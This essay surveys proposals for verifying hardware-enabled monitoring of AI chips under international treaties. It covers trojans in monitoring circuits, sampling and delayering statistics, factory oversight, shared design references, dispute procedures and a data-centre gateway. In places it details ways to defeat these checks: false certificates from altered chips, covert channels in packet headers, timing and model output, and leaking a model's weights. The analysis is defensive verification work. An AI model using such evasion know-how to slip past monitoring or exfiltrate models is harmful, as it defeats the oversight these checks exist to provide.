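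The chips could keep that record themselves. An AI chip might sign a certificate stating which program it ran and on what data, or slow down unless an inspector regularly renewed its licence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early list of ten methods, includes automatic reporting by chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" instead. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this small chip, and both would sit in the same tamper-proof enclosure.

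Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Four include monitoring built into the chips, and three include inspections of chip factories.

A trojan in the monitoring circuit could help either side. If it signed false certificates, the state running the chips (called the host, as in warhead inspections) could break the rules unnoticed. If it leaked data or shut the chips down, it would help the inspecting state. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the number of altered chips an attacker needs depends on the aim. Secretly training a large model would take many, but stealing a powerful model might take only one.

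In a treaty, the host and the inspecting state suspect each other, and either may also suspect the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues allow for a host government that gets chip designers, factories and cloud companies to help it cheat. The parties can't easily avoid a manufacturer they distrust, because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

### Checking samples against a disclosed design

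Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could check a chip from a supplier they distrust:

1. The designer discloses the design, either publicly or in a form that protects its secrets.
2. Inspectors delayer and scan a random sample of chips and compare the images with the claimed layout.
3. They extract the circuit from the layout and check that it matches the claimed netlist, with nothing added.
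4. If they also distrust the designer, they search the claimed design for backdoors, using formal verification and teams that try to break it.

Chip companies already delayer and scan chips to analyse failures and fight patent cases, although look-alike cells and changes in doping could escape a scan. Matching a scanned layout to its design code is harder. Inspectors could rerun the software that generated the layout, but it doesn't always produce the same one, and running it for a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list this matching problem as an open challenge, and found that most challenges on their list were receiving little or no research in early 2025.

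They also warn that a security block may be a decoy. A designer could copy a well-tested open-source block into a chip without connecting it properly to the rest, so inspectors have to trace its connections too. The designer's signing keys are another risk, because anyone who holds them can approve new firmware (the chip's built-in software) and change how a clean chip behaves. The parties would need a way to cancel those keys.

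### Scanning enough chips in time

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so a full inspection might finish too late to stop a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding it up by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, scanning several samples at the same time, and aiming many electron beams at one layer. Some machines that write photomasks already have 260,000 beams. Inspectors could also scan only the security block. All this would require more equipment, and using separate copies would destroy more chips.

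Using a separate copy for each layer also weakens the sampling, because each full set of images comes from up to 100 different chips. This doesn't matter if an altered mask has put the same trojan in every chip. But if only a tenth of the chips are infected and the trojan is visible in only one layer, each set has a one-in-ten chance of including an infected copy of that layer. To be 95% confident of imaging the trojan at least once, inspectors would need 29 sets, or 2,900 chips at 100 per set. If they could image every layer of the same chip, they would need only 29 chips.

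*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors evaluate a chip's design and confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match it. A small group of experts from each country might do this work under strict secrecy. Inspectors, cameras and interviews with staff at the factory would help show that it was making only what it had declared.

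Aarne and Petrie also propose checks at the factory. Each machine could be locked to the approved design unless a representative of an international body authorised a change. Each major bloc would have someone on site. Chips would go to testing laboratories and customers at random, so a corrupt factory couldn't choose where altered chips went. Laboratories would test about one finished chip in 1,000 extensively, and might image only some of those in detail.

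If an attacker altered 1,000 chips, a sample of that size would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If the laboratories imaged only a tenth of the sample, their chance of imaging an altered chip would fall to about 10%. If the attacker needed to alter only one chip, that chance would be one in 10,000. Aarne and Petrie expect the combined checks to make such an attack extremely difficult. If they are right, most of the protection comes from watching the factory rather than from taking chips apart.

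Two papers from April 2026 are more cautious about what is possible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as ready to use, but it cites Brundage and colleagues' view that the highest level of AI auditing, which includes destroying hardware samples to test them, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique protects a chip well enough. They recommend combining several and focusing on the chips where an attack would do the most harm.

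### When one laboratory reports a trojan

Suppose inspectors take 30 guarantee processors from a host's data centre, and the inspecting state's laboratory reports that one of them contains gates that aren't in the design file. The host replies that the laboratory mistook dust for circuitry, swapped the chip, or had an agent plant an altered chip in the data centre. The parties could test these explanations by combining methods from chip imaging and arms control, although the procedure below is an inference, not a published proposal.

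Repeat imaging should show whether a suspicious feature is dust. The host's experts clean the exposed layer and photograph it again with a different microscope. Dust will move or disappear, but real circuitry will stay where it is. The laboratory must stop as soon as it finds such a feature, because removing the next layer would destroy the evidence.

Joint custody can settle whether someone swapped the chip after the inspectors selected it. Both states seal the package and watch it being opened, but they also need a way to identify the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that ordinary serial numbers won't stop a determined opponent. They mention physical unclonable functions, which derive an identity from tiny natural differences between chips. If the reading taken at the data centre matches the one taken at the laboratory before delayering, the chip is almost certainly the same one.

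That reading doesn't show who had the chip before the inspectors selected it. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, reports that as many as ten parties may gain access to a secure processor during production and delivery.

Split samples help show how widespread the change is. Two laboratories can't both take apart the same chip from the start, so they have to examine different chips from the same random draw, and should keep a third group sealed in reserve. If an altered mask is responsible, both laboratories should find the extra gates. If only one chip in 30 is infected, the host's laboratory has a 36% chance of finding no infected chips in another 30, so a clean result wouldn't refute the accusation. It would need to examine 89 chips for a 95% chance of finding another infected one.

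The reserve chips can also help test a claim that someone planted the evidence. An agent could slip one altered chip into a data centre, but would find it much harder to alter chips that both states had sealed at the factory. If the sealed chips contain the same gates as the suspect chip, the change probably happened during manufacture.

Even then, the parties might not know whom the factory was working for. Gates that hide computations would benefit the host, while gates that shut chips down would benefit the inspecting state. But someone who wanted to frame the other side would choose a circuit that seemed to benefit that side. The parties may have to withdraw the batch without agreeing on who was responsible.

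The parties can avoid some disputes by agreeing on tolerances before the inspection, since foundries make small legitimate changes to the shapes in a layout and imaging produces false alarms. They could agree to count a cell as altered only if two microscopes show the same difference and the images clearly fit another cell type better than the expected one. They could also send each laboratory coded chips with known changes to measure how often it misses a change. Looser tolerances would reduce disputes but make trojans easier to hide, because an attacker will try to keep a trojan within them.

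### Four ways to share a reference

The table compares four arrangements. Aarne and Petrie raise the problem of agreeing on production rules and propose locking mismatched devices, but the other entries in the last column are inferences.

| Arrangement | Published or inferred | What each side still has to trust | Secrets disclosed | How it could deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open design written jointly | Published by Aarne and Petrie and by Baker and colleagues | The reviewers' ability to find flaws, and the checks on the foundry | The monitoring chip's full design | One side refuses to approve the design or a later correction |
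| Separate references that the chip must match | Mostly inferred | Its own reference and laboratory | The design, though each side's tests can stay secret | One side rejects every batch |
| A third-party laboratory | Published by Ilhan and colleagues | The laboratory's skill and independence | The design, to the laboratory | One side blocks the laboratory's appointment or rejects its findings |
| Devices from each side in parallel | Published by Aarne and Petrie | Its own device, and the part that compares the outputs | A shared specification, but not necessarily each side's circuit | One side's device forces a mismatch |

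**One open design.** Aarne and Petrie think sufficiently suspicious states may insist on a new design instead of adapting a commercial one. The designers would have to justify every choice to their rivals, which would make a subtle backdoor harder to include. To show why inspecting the finished design may not be enough, Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two US encryption standards.

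*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. It also suggests running the monitoring logic on an FPGA, whose regular structure may be easier to scan. The parties can load different but equivalent versions of the logic after manufacture, so the foundry can't easily predict which part to alter.

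A joint design would take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in monitoring would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in advanced AI development. Adding a separate monitoring chip to existing machines would be quicker, but the chip would need extra protection against disconnection.

Each state could keep its own reference, such as a circuit extracted from chips whose production it had watched, and accept a batch only if the samples matched it. Aarne and Petrie make a similar suggestion, that each major state could oversee production independently. With separate references, a corrupt laboratory on one side couldn't approve a bad batch alone. But if both references come from the same design file, both will contain any trojan in it.

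False alarms would also add up. If two states each wrongly rejected 5% of clean batches, and their errors were independent, nearly 10% of clean batches would fail at least one check. A state could also reject good batches on purpose. The treaty could require the rejecting state to show the other side the supposed deviation, although this might reveal how its secret tests work.

A **third-party laboratory** could check the reference. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral authorities, along with ways for chip companies to share data without revealing their secrets. Baker and colleagues think hosts may be more willing to trust a third party not to steal information or sabotage equipment. But a third party may take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services. It may also be hard to find a laboratory that can image advanced chips and has no close ties to either side.

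**Devices in parallel.** In Aarne and Petrie's version, each bloc designs and makes a security processor to the same specification. The device locks if the two processors' outputs differ, so one bloc can't use a backdoor in its own processor without the other noticing. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they didn't expect the blocs to collude. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

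As with any comparison between suppliers, the two processors have to come from separate foundries. Two foundries should be easier to find for a simple monitoring chip, because it doesn't need the newest manufacturing process.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest three processors that vote, so that one faulty processor can't decide the result. With only two blocs, the third processor would have to come from an outside supplier that both blocs accept. Petrie and Aarne warn that using several suppliers may increase the risk of a single compromised processor sabotaging the AI chip.

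### A gateway with no shared processor

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of parallel devices to a whole data centre in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their gateway sits on every cable that carries data between the centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. A device from each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the two and uses the result to overwrite the parts of each data packet's header that could hide a message.
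2. The gateway releases packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it harder to send a message through their timing.
3. The inspecting state's processor computes hashes of the data, and only these hashes go to the inspecting state.
4. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the host a copy of the hashes. The host can check that they are correct and that nothing else is leaving on that fibre.
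5. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The host sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the work without showing the data to the inspecting state.

The host also supplies a device that controls the timing of the hashes, and the inspecting state checks that device through another splitter. Neither side has to accept the other's processors as clean, because each side can check the other's outputs. If the host misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would detect the misreporting about 96% of the time.

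The arrangement avoids a shared golden reference for the gateway, but the parties still have to trust the facility that checks the data. The gateway is only a design so far. It works only if no data can leave by another route, such as radio signals, and it doesn't directly detect forbidden work that stays inside the data centre.

Even the permitted output could hide information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could conceal about 0.1 bits in each token, the small piece of text a language model produces at each step. At that rate, a fully used data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that making a model's output exactly repeatable would reduce this leak.

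### What the parties would have to reveal

A separate monitoring chip would let the AI chip's designer keep most of its trade secrets, because inspectors wouldn't need the AI chip's full layout. If the monitoring is part of the AI chip, inspectors have to see at least the security block and its connections. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may do less harm than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken many designs for leading AI chips. A company that believes its design is still secret probably won't be persuaded by this.

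Software could compare a confidential design with scans and reveal only whether they match. But Baker and colleagues note that such technologies are secure only on hardware that the inspecting state already has reason to trust. The parties would therefore have to accept one computer before they could use it to check others.

Publishing everything also has a drawback, because a host could study the monitoring system for ways around it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. Hiding the choice of tests makes more sense than hiding the circuit, since the foundry already has the layout.

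### If the parties still disagree

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires a host to turn off its chips if the treaty's technical body decides it can't be sure how the host is using them. Inspectors or other approved methods must then confirm that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a complete shutdown to remain reliable even when monitoring doesn't, provided all the chips are in known facilities where an operator can cut the power from one point.

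A shutdown needs no golden reference, because inspectors can check that a chip has no power without knowing what is inside it. But *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that states would lose the economic benefits of running existing AI systems. They could instead show inspectors everything the chips were doing, but this would reveal far more than a hash or a certificate.

The fallback also affects who gains from a dispute. If chips must stay off until the inspecting state is satisfied, that state can hurt the host with a false accusation. If they keep running until someone proves there is a trojan, a cheating host gains from every delay. A treaty could reduce both incentives by requiring the host to shut down only the disputed batch at first, and the accuser to turn off an equal amount of its own computing power. This remedy is an inference, and it would be fair only if both sides depended about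 equally on their chips.
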